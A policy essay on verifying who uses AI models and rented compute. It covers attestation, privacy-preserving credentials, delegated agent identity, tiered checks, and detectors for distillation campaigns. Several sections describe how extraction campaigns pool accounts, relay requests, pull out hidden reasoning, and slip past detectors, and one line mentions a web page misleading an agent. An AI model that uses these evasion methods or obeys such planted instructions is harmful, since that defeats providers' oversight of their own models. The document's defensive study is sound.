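For people, the best common method is a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When Ana, a developer at Larkfield, registers one, the device creates a key pair for the provider's website. At each sign-in, the website sends a random number, Ana touches the device and sometimes enters a PIN, and the device signs the number and the website's address. A fake website can't use the signature to sign in as Ana because it contains the fake website's address instead of the provider's.

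Touching a hardware authentication device for every API call is impractical, and software that runs overnight may have no one present to do it. Instead, a user can sign in with the device at the start, and the provider then issues short-lived tokens to the user's program. This doesn't prove that the registered user is the one signing in, because they can lend the device to a friend and share the PIN. The device also doesn't establish the user's name, so somebody has to check that separately at enrolment.

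Device attestation adds evidence about the machine. The manufacturer puts a private key in each device's security chip and signs a certificate for it. As the device starts, the chip records fingerprints of the software that loads. The provider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with those fingerprints. The provider can then tell a real phone from a program imitating one, which makes opening thousands of fake accounts much more expensive. It is still possible, because some businesses run racks of real phones. Developers use old laptops, unusual operating systems and virtual machines, and a strict attestation requirement would reject many of these machines.

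### What attestation says about a machine and its user

The internet standard for remote attestation separates three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with known good values, such as the fingerprints of approved software. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. If Larkfield's server requests access to a restricted model, the server is the attester, the chip's manufacturer might act as verifier, and the model provider is the relying party.

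The separation is useful because the model provider doesn't have to keep up with every security chip and software update. But the provider then depends on the verifier's competence and honesty, as well as on the chip. The verifier may also learn which customers use which AI companies.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can sign a fingerprint of the program running there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses using this to let customers check whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertised. The signed fingerprint would be evidence about the provider's machine and would not identify any customer.

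A provider could use the same technology to check a reseller. The reseller would run its gateway in a TEE, using published software that signs in each user and attaches the same pseudonym to all of that user's requests. The provider would accept requests only from that software. This would stop a dishonest reseller from presenting one heavy user as a thousand light ones, but users could still share logins.

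The reseller would also own the machine, which is a serious weakness. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine and equipment that costs less than $1,000. A large cloud company has little reason to attack its own processors, but a reseller making money from forbidden customers might have one.

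Proof of location has a similar gap, because it locates the chip and not the customer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip signs a challenge from a server in Singapore and the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would help an official looking for smuggled chips, but the customer could still be logging in from Shanghai. The new BIS rule on remote access depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so even a perfect check of the chip's location would not show whether a data centre needs a licence.

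### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Larkfield may be willing to prove that it has no Chinese parent but not to give every AI company a list of its investors. It could ask an approved issuer, such as a bank or an auditor, to trace its ownership once and sign a digital credential that states the results.

With **selective disclosure**, the issuer combines each fact with its own random number, calculates a fingerprint of each combination, and signs the list of fingerprints. Larkfield shows the provider the signed list, one fact, and that fact's random number. The provider recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list. The random numbers stop the provider from guessing the other facts from their fingerprints. This is fairly easy to build, but Larkfield can only reveal facts as the issuer wrote them. If the credential contains the parent's country but not the statement "not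 under a restricted parent", Larkfield has to reveal the country. Larkfield also shows the same signed list each time, so two providers could compare lists and see that they have the same customer.

A **zero-knowledge proof** avoids both problems. It is a calculation that proves to the provider that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Larkfield would prove that it has a credential with a valid signature from an approved issuer, and that the parent's country in the credential is not on the restricted list. It does not show the credential, the signature or the country, and each proof looks different from the last. Google introduced zero-knowledge proofs of age in its Wallet app in 2025, so the mathematics is practical on a phone.

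If no two proofs look alike, however, the provider can't add up a customer's use, and a threshold is useless. The usual solution is a pseudonym that stays the same at one provider:

pseudonym = hash(customer's secret, provider's name)

The issuer makes sure each customer gets only one secret. Larkfield then has one pseudonym at OpenAI and another at Anthropic, so each company can count Larkfield's use, but the two can't match their records. A registry that needed to add up use across providers could replace the provider's name with its own, but customers would lose some privacy.

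All of this depends on the issuer tracing the owners properly. The issuer also has to say which ownership test it applied, because different tests can give different results for the same company.

Revocation is a bigger difficulty because a company's parent, unlike a person's age, can change without warning. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, but the provider can't look up a credential it never sees. Larkfield would have to prove, also in zero knowledge, that its credential was not on the list, which is possible but makes the system more complicated. A simpler solution is for credentials to expire every month, though one could still be wrong for up to a month and the issuer would have to keep checking.

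**Personhood credentials**, which researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere proposed in 2024, prove only that the holder is a real person. An issuer gives each person one credential, perhaps after checking a passport, and the person can use it under a different pseudonym at each service. One person could then open only one account per issuer at each provider.

People can lend or sell their credentials. Keeping a credential in a phone that requires a fingerprint stops theft, but a willing lender can still unlock the phone and approve a request. Anthropic counted more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, and Alibaba has more than 100,000 employees. A credential that proved only that its holder was a person would not have stopped Alibaba from borrowing its employees' credentials.

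### When an AI agent sends the request

An agent often uses its user's own API key, so the provider cannot tell whether Ana or her software sent a request. With delegated identity, Ana signs in with her hardware key and approves a grant that lets the agent use a specific model, for up to 5 million tokens, until Friday. The provider then issues an access token that names Ana as the person responsible and the agent as the sender. This access token works only with the agent's own private key. An internet standard for exchanging such tokens already has a field for the party acting on somebody else's behalf.

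If the agent starts another agent, it can pass on no more permission than it has. It might grant the new agent 500,000 tokens until Thursday. When the new agent sends a request, the provider checks each signature in the chain and confirms that no grant is wider than the one before it. If Ana cancels her approval, every grant that came from it should stop working. In practice, this requires either short expiry times or a check with the provider on each request.

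The chain shows who authorised the work. It does not show that Ana wanted a particular request, since a malicious web page might have contained instructions that misled the agent. It also does not show who benefits from the answers, since Ana could authorise an agent solely to answer strangers' questions.

Companies can also relay requests without their customers' knowledge. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. If Anthropic had required each end user to sign a grant naming Claude, Moonshot would have had to tell its customers about Claude to get their signatures. But Moonshot could have signed in their place, so the requirement would help only if Anthropic also had some evidence that each signer was a separate person.

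Delegation requires developers to register each agent, decide what it may do, and keep records of those permissions. A company with thousands of short-lived agents would have to automate this. It would probably start with the few agents that can spend large sums or use restricted models.

### Linking accounts by payment, device and traffic

A willing accomplice can pass any of these checks, so providers also look at how accounts behave. The simplest method is to check whether supposedly separate customers share something, such as a bank card, a device, an internet address or unusual software settings. Anthropic used this method on the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026.

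By September it had found much larger campaigns. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the total for the three companies in February. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day each. Xiaomi's averaged about 13, and those in the Moonshot relay fewer than six. A per-account limit would have been as ineffective against Xiaomi and the Moonshot relay as against the February campaigns.

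Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Such sharing helps investigators find accounts but makes it harder to tell who is behind them, because a link between two accounts may only mean their users bought access from the same service.

One account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to help write a grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The logins led to the reseller but did not identify the customer who wrote the application.

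Some intermediaries remove the evidence that providers need to identify users. In their September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account and automatically obscure details about their users. They also describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, traces another operation back to the first week of July. Its operators got the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning through ordinary interactions rather than a break-in, so no check on the credential would have stopped them.

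### Detecting a campaign from its questions

If shared cards and addresses are missing, the provider still has the prompts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whether a batch of prompts as a whole differs from normal traffic. Their software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the new batch and a batch of normal prompts:

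MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the batches contain the same sort of prompts, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the averages within the batches are both 0.6 and the average between them is 0.5, the result is 0.2. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds 95% of the results from comparing normal batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

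Liu and colleagues tried this on fourteen pairs of attack and normal datasets, in batches of 1,500 prompts. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches.

| Share of the batch that came from the attacker | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.0% |

The method needs large batches. On five of the pairs, with 5% attack traffic, it detected 74.4% of batches of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2% of batches of 100. It also needs a clean sample of normal traffic. When attack prompts made up 5% of that sample, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. An alarm applies to a whole batch, so someone still has to work out which accounts are responsible.

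The datasets probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Some of the attackers sent text based on Wikipedia to a system that normally received film reviews, and almost any comparison would reveal the change of subject. When an attacker chose prompts closer to normal ones, detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the model trained on the answers also fell, from 76% to 67%.

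*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test, which added campaigns spread over 50 accounts to real chatbot conversations. A version of the MMD test that should have raised false alarms in 1% of weeks did so in 11.6%. It caught 60% of campaigns that asked generated maths questions and 32% of those that asked for code, even though the campaign made up at least 14% of the accounts. Randomly mixed batches of old prompts do not reproduce the weekly changes in normal users' interests, or the way groups of users ask similar questions for innocent reasons, such as a homework deadline.

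Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose interests shift in the same direction. In 17 weeks of data he kept aside, they caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns at a false alarm rate of about 2%. The best of them caught 50% to 96% of campaigns that mixed in ordinary prompts. None caught a campaign made up of real users' prompts with the useful topics slightly over-represented. However, in Khilar's tests, a small model trained on the answers from such a campaign gained at most 42% as much as one trained on the answers from an easily detected campaign.

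The detectors also can't tell copying a model from testing it. One detector flagged groups of accounts that were only running a standard maths test about 80% of the time. Khilar found no usable detector when the campaign had 2.5% or less of the accounts, and its share could be much smaller at a large provider, where fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. He also warns that a campaign relaying real users' requests may look exactly like real use. Moonshot and DeepSeek were sending Anthropic requests of this kind.

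### Detecting a campaign from its timing

Request timing may reveal a campaign whose prompts look normal. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares an account used for distillation with a heavy ordinary user. Both have four or five sessions a day with a few dozen requests in each, but the distillation account's requests arrive about 3 seconds apart, while the ordinary user's arrive about 12 seconds apart and at much more varied intervals. These figures are settings for a simulation, so they illustrate what to look for but don't show how well timing identifies such accounts.

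Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures the timing of requests across accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 keys. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and then sends the next request with a different key. At most eight keys are busy at once, and whenever one falls idle, another soon starts. Forty independent users would not take turns like this, so the number of keys busy at once would vary much more.

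The method works best when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. The tests included up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial AI service. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest within 20 minutes with a score of 0.92 to 1.00, for several common ways of sharing keys. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. At 0.92, with 3,000 innocent accounts, an average of about 240 would rank above a given campaign account. That is accurate enough to choose which accounts to investigate, but not to ban them automatically.

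Searching for campaigns failed on the commercial data when there were no known accounts to start from. A campaign can also escape detection by giving each copy of its program one key and never switching keys. This doesn't slow the campaign if the provider's usage limits are loose, but tight limits can cut its speed to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports better results from the company's own defences, with early evidence of a 90% to 99% fall in the data that distillers collect. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack, and its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. Anthropic sees payments, devices and full conversations, so it should do better than an outside researcher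 with one kind of evidence. But it can measure the fall in collected data only for campaigns it knows about.

The classifiers look for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. A distiller who uses only summaries therefore still gets a capable model and may be harder to detect.

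Even a correct link between accounts does not show that anyone has done something wrong. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys, and its timing looked just like a campaign's, so the provider needs to check the payment records or ask the company to explain. Anthropic can require an account to verify its identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer can complete this check in a few minutes, whereas a mistaken ban could take its product offline.

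## Choosing how much proof to require

A provider could ask every customer for a passport, a list of shareholders and a hardware key, or only for a working bank card. Most will choose something in between. But regulators and other providers can't rely on a provider's verification unless they know exactly what the customer proved.

### What an attestation has to settle

An attestation is a statement about a person, company or machine that an identified party makes in a form others can check. A standard for attestations must specify what is being attested, who vouches for it, what evidence they keep, how long the attestation is valid, and who is liable if it is false.

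Larkfield, the invented Delaware company that wants 1,000 H100s in Norway, could claim that on March 3, 2027, neither it nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This claim refers to one legal test and one date, so an investigator could later show if it was false. A claim to have "passed KYC" would not be useful, because the same company can pass one ownership test and fail another.

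Larkfield could vouch for itself. The provider could vouch for Larkfield instead, but it earns nothing from the rental unless Larkfield passes. An accounting firm has less stake in the rental, though it has some reason to please Larkfield if Larkfield hired it. That problem would be reduced if a regulator chose the firm and Larkfield paid the bill.

The 2024 US proposal for cloud providers is a good starting point for evidence requirements. It would have made providers keep a customer's identifying details, a "copy or description" of each document they relied on, the results of other checks, and an explanation of how they resolved any serious discrepancy (Federal Register, 2024). An auditor could redo the check from those records. Because a description would be enough, a provider could record the number and expiry date of a French passport without keeping a picture of it.

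Proof of ownership goes out of date faster than proof of identity, because a company can get a new parent overnight while a person's name rarely changes. The proposal let the provider decide when to repeat checks. A standard could instead set an expiry date for each claim, perhaps five years for the signatory's identity and one year for ownership, and require Larkfield to report a new parent within ten days.

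Liability is the hardest part of choosing how much proof to require. Under the proposal, a company that broke the rules faced civil penalties, criminal fines or up to 20 years in prison, according to the law firm WSGR. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report from a committee of industry executives that advises the president, explains that providers also have little legal protection if they cut off an innocent customer by mistake. A provider facing both risks will probably turn away doubtful customers, because it has more to fear from prosecution than from rejecting a legitimate start-up.

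It would be fairer to hold the customer liable for lies, the issuer for careless checks, and the provider for ignoring warning signs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, wants a safe harbour, which would protect providers from punishment if they follow specified steps. This is reasonable as long as the steps are strict enough that some applicants would fail them.

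### Six kinds of proof

Nobody has compared the main methods side by side, so most of these ratings are judgments based on how each method works.

| Method | Assurance | Cost | Delay | Privacy | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Low: the customer said so | Almost nothing | Minutes | Good | Very easy: lie |
| Document checks | Moderate for identity, low for control | Tens of dollars or less | Minutes to days | Poor if the provider keeps copies | Fairly easy: borrow or buy an ID |
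| Ownership tracing | Fairly high for simple companies | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Days to months | Reveals investors | Harder: use nominees or shell companies |
| Key-bound credentials | High that an enrolled key signed the request | Moderate to set up, low per request | Minutes after set-up | Lets the provider link all of a customer's requests | Easy with an accomplice: forward other people's requests |
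| Privacy-preserving credentials | Only as good as the issuer's check | High to build, low per use | Minutes after the issuer's check | Best | Borrow a credential or find a careless issuer |
| Independent audit | Fairly high that the provider follows its procedures | High, mostly for the provider | Weeks, but customers needn't wait | The auditor sees a sample | Harder: fake the records |

A large renter needs several of these. Ownership tracing would identify Larkfield's parent but not who uses the chips. A key-bound credential would show only that Larkfield's server sent a request.

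Self-certification is more useful than its rating suggests when the provider can't find out the facts for itself. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' statements about whether they were training large models. But the threat of prosecution for lying won't deter a company with no staff or assets within prosecutors' reach.

### One million accounts

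Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and restricted parties control 1,000 of them. Its check catches 90% of the restricted parties and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 900 accounts and wrongly flags 9,990:

900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flagged customers have done nothing wrong. The check is fairly accurate, but restricted parties are so rare that a 1% error rate among honest customers produces far more false flags than correct ones.

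Now suppose the provider applies the same check only to its 10,000 heaviest users, 500 of whom are restricted parties. Restricted parties then make up 5% of the accounts it checks, instead of 0.1%.

| | Check every account | Check only above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Restricted parties flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,990 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 83% |
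| Restricted parties missed | 100 | 550 |

The threshold cuts the number of wrongly flagged customers by 99%, but the provider finds only half as many restricted parties. It misses 50 above the threshold because the check fails, and 500 below the threshold because it never checks them.

Those 500 accounts matter little for stopping one company from renting a large cluster, unless several of them belong to the same company, but they matter a great deal for stopping someone from getting a few dangerous answers from a model. They also matter for stopping distillation campaigns spread over many small accounts, so a provider should link related accounts before it applies the threshold.

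Restricted parties will also adapt to the threshold. If 400 of the 500 heavy users split their work among smaller accounts, the check finds 90 of the remaining 100 and still flags about 95 honest customers. Fewer than half of the flags are then correct, and the provider misses 910 restricted parties.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would again flag 810 restricted parties and about 100 honest customers among the 10,890 flagged accounts, so 89% of the accounts still flagged would belong to restricted parties. But two checks often share a weakness. For example, an honest customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list may fail both.

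Checking everyone is also expensive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reports that Commerce estimated 20 minutes and $39 per review. At that rate, checking a million accounts would cost $39 million, and checking 10,000 would cost $390,000. The coalition contrasts this with a survey in which banks reported that a review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Those reviews probably involved much more complicated customers than a student renting one processor, so neither estimate suits every account. Even at $500 per review, checking the 10,000 heaviest users would cost $5 million, compared with $500 million for all million accounts.

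### Results from bank KYC

Banks have spent far more than this checking customers. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

The benefits are much harder to find. A study by the criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari found no evidence that money laundering has declined since 1989, when governments set up the present system, according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. Authorities recover less than 5% of the money. The checks may still be useful, because nobody knows how much laundering there would have been without them. Reuter and Nazzari also found that banks' reports had helped police catch drug dealers.

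Better evidence comes from researchers who posed as customers. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) describe forming shell companies and using them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for corporate accounts. Some of the companies looked like corruption or terrorist-financing risks, and others looked harmless. International rules tell banks to check risky customers more carefully, but the banks replied, offered accounts and properly identified owners at nearly the same rates for both groups. The amount of money on offer made little difference either. One explanation is that banks follow the same routine for every customer.

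Researchers also tested the firms that set up and sell shell companies. In 2010–11 and again in 2020–21, they sent these firms thousands of emails from fictitious consultants, asking what identity documents the firms required. In the first round, almost half of the replies did not ask for certified documents. Governments tightened their rules over the next decade, but preliminary results in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) showed no sign of improvement and suggested that compliance might even have fallen.

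One encouraging result from the same research is that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries (*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, 2014). Large countries had spent years pressing the havens to tighten their laws, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues think this pressure had some effect on what firms there actually did.

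Penalties can also change behaviour. Egan and Heim write that few American banks met their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. The threat of penalties doesn't always deter banks, however. In 2024, decades after banks had learned that regulators would enforce the rules, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for letting drug traffickers and other launderers use its accounts.

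A standard for AI access should therefore specify which customers need which checks, rather than just call for a "risk-based" approach, which banks were told to take and mostly didn't. It should also discourage providers from relaxing those checks to win a large sale, because firms selling shell companies complied less often when researchers offered to pay extra.

Unlike a bank, a frontier-scale chip provider can have someone investigate each large customer properly, because it has far fewer of them than a bank has account holders.

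### Privacy and people without the right papers

Privacy advocates object most strongly to collecting the data at all. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) warns that large stores of customer records attract both hackers and government demands. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) also warns about hackers and is especially concerned for journalists and dissidents. Neither measures the risk, but it is real. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age.

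CDT wants providers to destroy documents promptly after confirming that a customer is a US person, and to keep less data about foreigners and delete it sooner. But an auditor can't recheck a destroyed document. As a compromise, providers could delete most ID images within days, keep a written description of each, and hold a small random sample in encrypted form until the next audit. Privacy-preserving credentials would go further by leaving the documents with the issuer, which hackers could still attack.

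The privacy objection is weaker for companies that rent hundreds of chips. A list of Larkfield's investors may be commercially sensitive, but it isn't comparable to the home address of a dissident who wants help editing an article.

CDT also points out that few documents prove someone is an American citizen or permanent resident. A passport or green card does, but a driving licence does not, because foreign visitors can get one. This objection somewhat overstates the problem with the 2024 proposal, which also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. Still, a provider would have trouble confirming the location of a customer it deals with only online.

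Hundreds of millions of people have no official ID, and others have ID that the provider's software doesn't recognise. Foreign nationals with valid papers may still lose access because refusing them is cheaper than investigating. Reuter gives the hypothetical example of a Russian student at an American university whose bank closes his account after money arrives from home. An AI provider could easily treat an Iranian researcher in Toronto the same way, even though the BIS rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered and doesn't cover researchers because of their nationality.

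Mistakes can take a long time to correct. Maryland Today describes a retiree whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit. She was a victim of identity theft, but she needed 16 months and a lawyer to clear her name with the bank, which never explained what it had done. A standard should entitle a refused customer to a reason where possible, another way to prove the same fact, and a decision from a person within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. The provider could restrict the account during the appeal instead of closing it.

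### Conflicts with data-protection law

Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud provider hand over customer details. CDT argues that the 2024 proposal would have forced providers to break this law by automatically reporting foreign customers who trained large models. The proposal's record-keeping requirement did not raise the same problem. A government registry of large renters might well raise it, so Congress would probably have to authorise one.

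The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Companies may process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or member-state law, so an American rule isn't enough by itself. A provider would need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, and would have to show that it needed each piece of data.

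This is easier to show for the parent company of a customer renting 1,000 chips than for the home address of everyone on a free trial. A European issuer could also keep the personal records in Europe and send an American provider only a signed statement about the customer's ownership. Several people told NSTAC that Europeans might see American identity checks as another surveillance programme, and this arrangement would help with that concern.

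### Small providers and customers who leave

Commerce estimated the total cost of its proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, and said it lacked the data to calculate the benefits. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thinks even the upper figure is too low, because the unclear definition of IaaS might cover ordinary web hosting, and there are about 200 million active websites. One of its members estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks.

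This comes from a single unnamed company in a group that opposes the rule, but the problem is plausible. A provider that signs up 1,000 customers a year would spend $1,000 per first-year customer before checking any of them. The cost matters much less when the duty covers only very large customers. If a small provider earns $17 million a year from a customer at the BIS threshold, a $4,500 review is less than 0.03% of that revenue.

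Small research groups have a similar problem as customers. A university laboratory may have visitors from a dozen countries and no one assigned to fill in ownership forms. The university could verify the laboratory once and issue credentials to its members, so students don't have to repeat the process with every provider.

Cloud companies mostly argue that identity checks are the wrong tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) calls KYC costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and prefers established security practices. CCIA (2024), an association of large technology companies, also doubts that the proposed checks would work. NSTAC likewise concluded that KYC was unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure, because skilled attackers would pose as Americans or use other people's accounts. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the Institute for Security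 and Technology (IST), a think tank, reports that the stolen cloud credentials criminals trade are often for dormant accounts.

But NSTAC relied on briefings and acknowledged that it had seen no rigorous study comparing the options. It was also considering cyberattacks rather than export controls, which depend on who owns the customer.

Microsoft's position is more moderate. It called for KYC for powerful AI systems in 2023, as Egan and Heim note, but objected to how much data Commerce wanted. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that the company asked Commerce to remove the "burdensome and ineffective" parts. This position makes sense, although a large company can bear the remaining costs more easily than its smaller competitors.

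Chip companies worry more about losing sales. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) warned that complicated controls would push customers towards foreign suppliers, and doubted that BIS had enough staff to enforce them. That rule would have given most countries the same quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, so India's quota would have been no larger than Luxembourg's. The new remote-access rule is much narrower and uses the existing Country Group D:5 list, as the association preferred. The association's complaint that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated still applies, since the TPP of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years.

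There is little direct evidence on how many customers would leave. One person told NSTAC that customers had refused to provide extra information under another government's KYC rule, which had hurt the company's business there. Others predicted gains for Alibaba and Huawei. A customer can't escape the new BIS rule by moving to a foreign provider with controlled American chips, but someone who only wants to use a model can download an open-weight one and run it themselves. Chinese models, many of them open, are only months behind the American leaders. For many ordinary jobs, that gap is a small drawback compared with an identity check, and no API provider would see how the person used the model.

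### One standard or several tiers

Egan and Heim make the best case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI compute. They argue that checking the largest customers would let the government see who is building frontier models. They expect the cost to be low because few customers would cross a high threshold, and those customers already keep ownership information for their banks. They recommend light checks for everyone and thorough checks for customers above the threshold.

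The experience of banks is the best argument against relying on paperwork. It shows that a determined company can hide its owners, and that a provider may fill in the forms without checking carefully. Egan and Heim also hoped that a new American ownership register would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. This makes spot checks on large customers, which they also suggest, more important.

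A single standard of proof would not suit every customer. One strict enough for a 1,000-chip cluster would be excessive for a student, and the checks appropriate for a student would not identify Larkfield's parent. A single standard would still be simpler, since customers would know what to expect, and it would prevent anyone from avoiding a check by staying small.

Tiers work better if they depend on both scale and capability. One possible version would be:

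| Access | Proof required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, or under 1,200,000 TPP (about 76 H100s) | Working payment method; signed statement of where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters |
| 1,200,000 to 6,000,000 TPP | Company registration; signed list of owners; screening; statement of chips rented elsewhere |
| Over 6,000,000 TPP (about 379 H100s) | Ownership traced to the top; verified signatory; key-bound credentials; possible unannounced audit |
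| Model with restricted capabilities, at any volume | Verified individual; evidence of a legitimate need; hardware key; prompt reporting of lost credentials |

The third tier begins at half the BIS threshold so that the provider has time to finish its checks before the customer reaches the full threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold for the same reason. They also expect most customers to be far below the threshold or far above it. That was likely for frontier training runs in 2023, but plenty of ordinary companies may rent a few hundred chips, so the middle tiers could have many customers.

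The restricted-model tier should require ownership tracing only when the customer is a company. A student using an ordinary model should never have to provide a passport just because someone else might misuse a different model.

### Who approves the standard

Government approval gives a provider the most legal certainty, but it needs staff who understand both corporate ownership and cloud computing. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN to support a system that banks had been running for decades.

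Industry can update its rules faster. IST studied whether providers could form a consortium to qualify for the 2024 proposal's exemption from identity checks. But a consortium might set standards weak enough for every member to meet. Large members could also choose methods that suit their own systems and are expensive for small competitors.

Government can define the claims to be verified, such as where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and set the maximum error rates. Industry can then choose the documents and software. That way, officials don't specify a type of identity check that is out of date by the time the rule appears.

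Mutual recognition would let an American provider accept an attestation from an approved issuer in, say, Norway or Japan, so Larkfield would have to prove its ownership only once. But customers might look for the most lenient issuer. Egan and Heim propose an international body for compute controls modelled on FATF, which publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards. The shell-company tests suggest that such a body should base recognition on how issuers perform when someone tries to fool them, not only on each country's laws.

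### Testing the standard

Governments already send teenagers to try to buy cigarettes to see whether shops ask for ID. A regulator could similarly authorise testers to apply for AI access. The testers would need legal permission in advance, because giving a provider false ownership details might otherwise be an offence.

The trials could follow the design of the bank and shell-company experiments. The testers would create several kinds of customer, including an openly Chinese-owned subsidiary, a company that hides its Chinese parent behind two shells, and an honest start-up with a foreign founder. They would assign these customers to providers at random and record whether each provider granted access, refused it, asked for the right evidence or never replied. Findley, Gullo and colleagues approached each firm twice, at least three months apart, to make the firm less likely to notice the test.

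The test needs to include honest applicants, because otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. Testers should also vary nationality while keeping everything else the same, to see whether providers reject foreigners just to avoid the work of checking them.

Some trials should continue after enrolment. The testers could change the company's parent, lend the API key to somebody in another country, or let a second company use the chips, and see how long the provider takes to notice. They should run only harmless jobs and stay below any legal limit unless they have a licence.

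Small trials give imprecise error rates. If a provider accepts 10 of 100 restricted test companies, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Measuring a 1% rate of wrongful refusals among honest customers takes many more applications. With 10 wrongful refusals in 1,000 trials, the plausible range is still about 0.5% to 1.8%. Pooling results across providers would help, as would having auditors review a random sample of real refusals.

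This would not be especially expensive. Shell companies cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars each, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues, so 100 might cost $30,000 to $300,000. An evader pays the same prices, which is a good reason to test whether a shell company is enough to defeat the check.

Providers should publish the share of restricted test customers they accepted and the share of honest ones they refused, along with the number of trials, the typical waiting time and the share of appeals that succeeded. Results for each tier would be more useful than one average, since thousands of easy checks on small customers could hide failures among the few large ones. Naming the worst provider immediately would show evaders where to apply, so the regulator could first give each provider six months to fix its weaknesses, then test it again and publish both sets of results.
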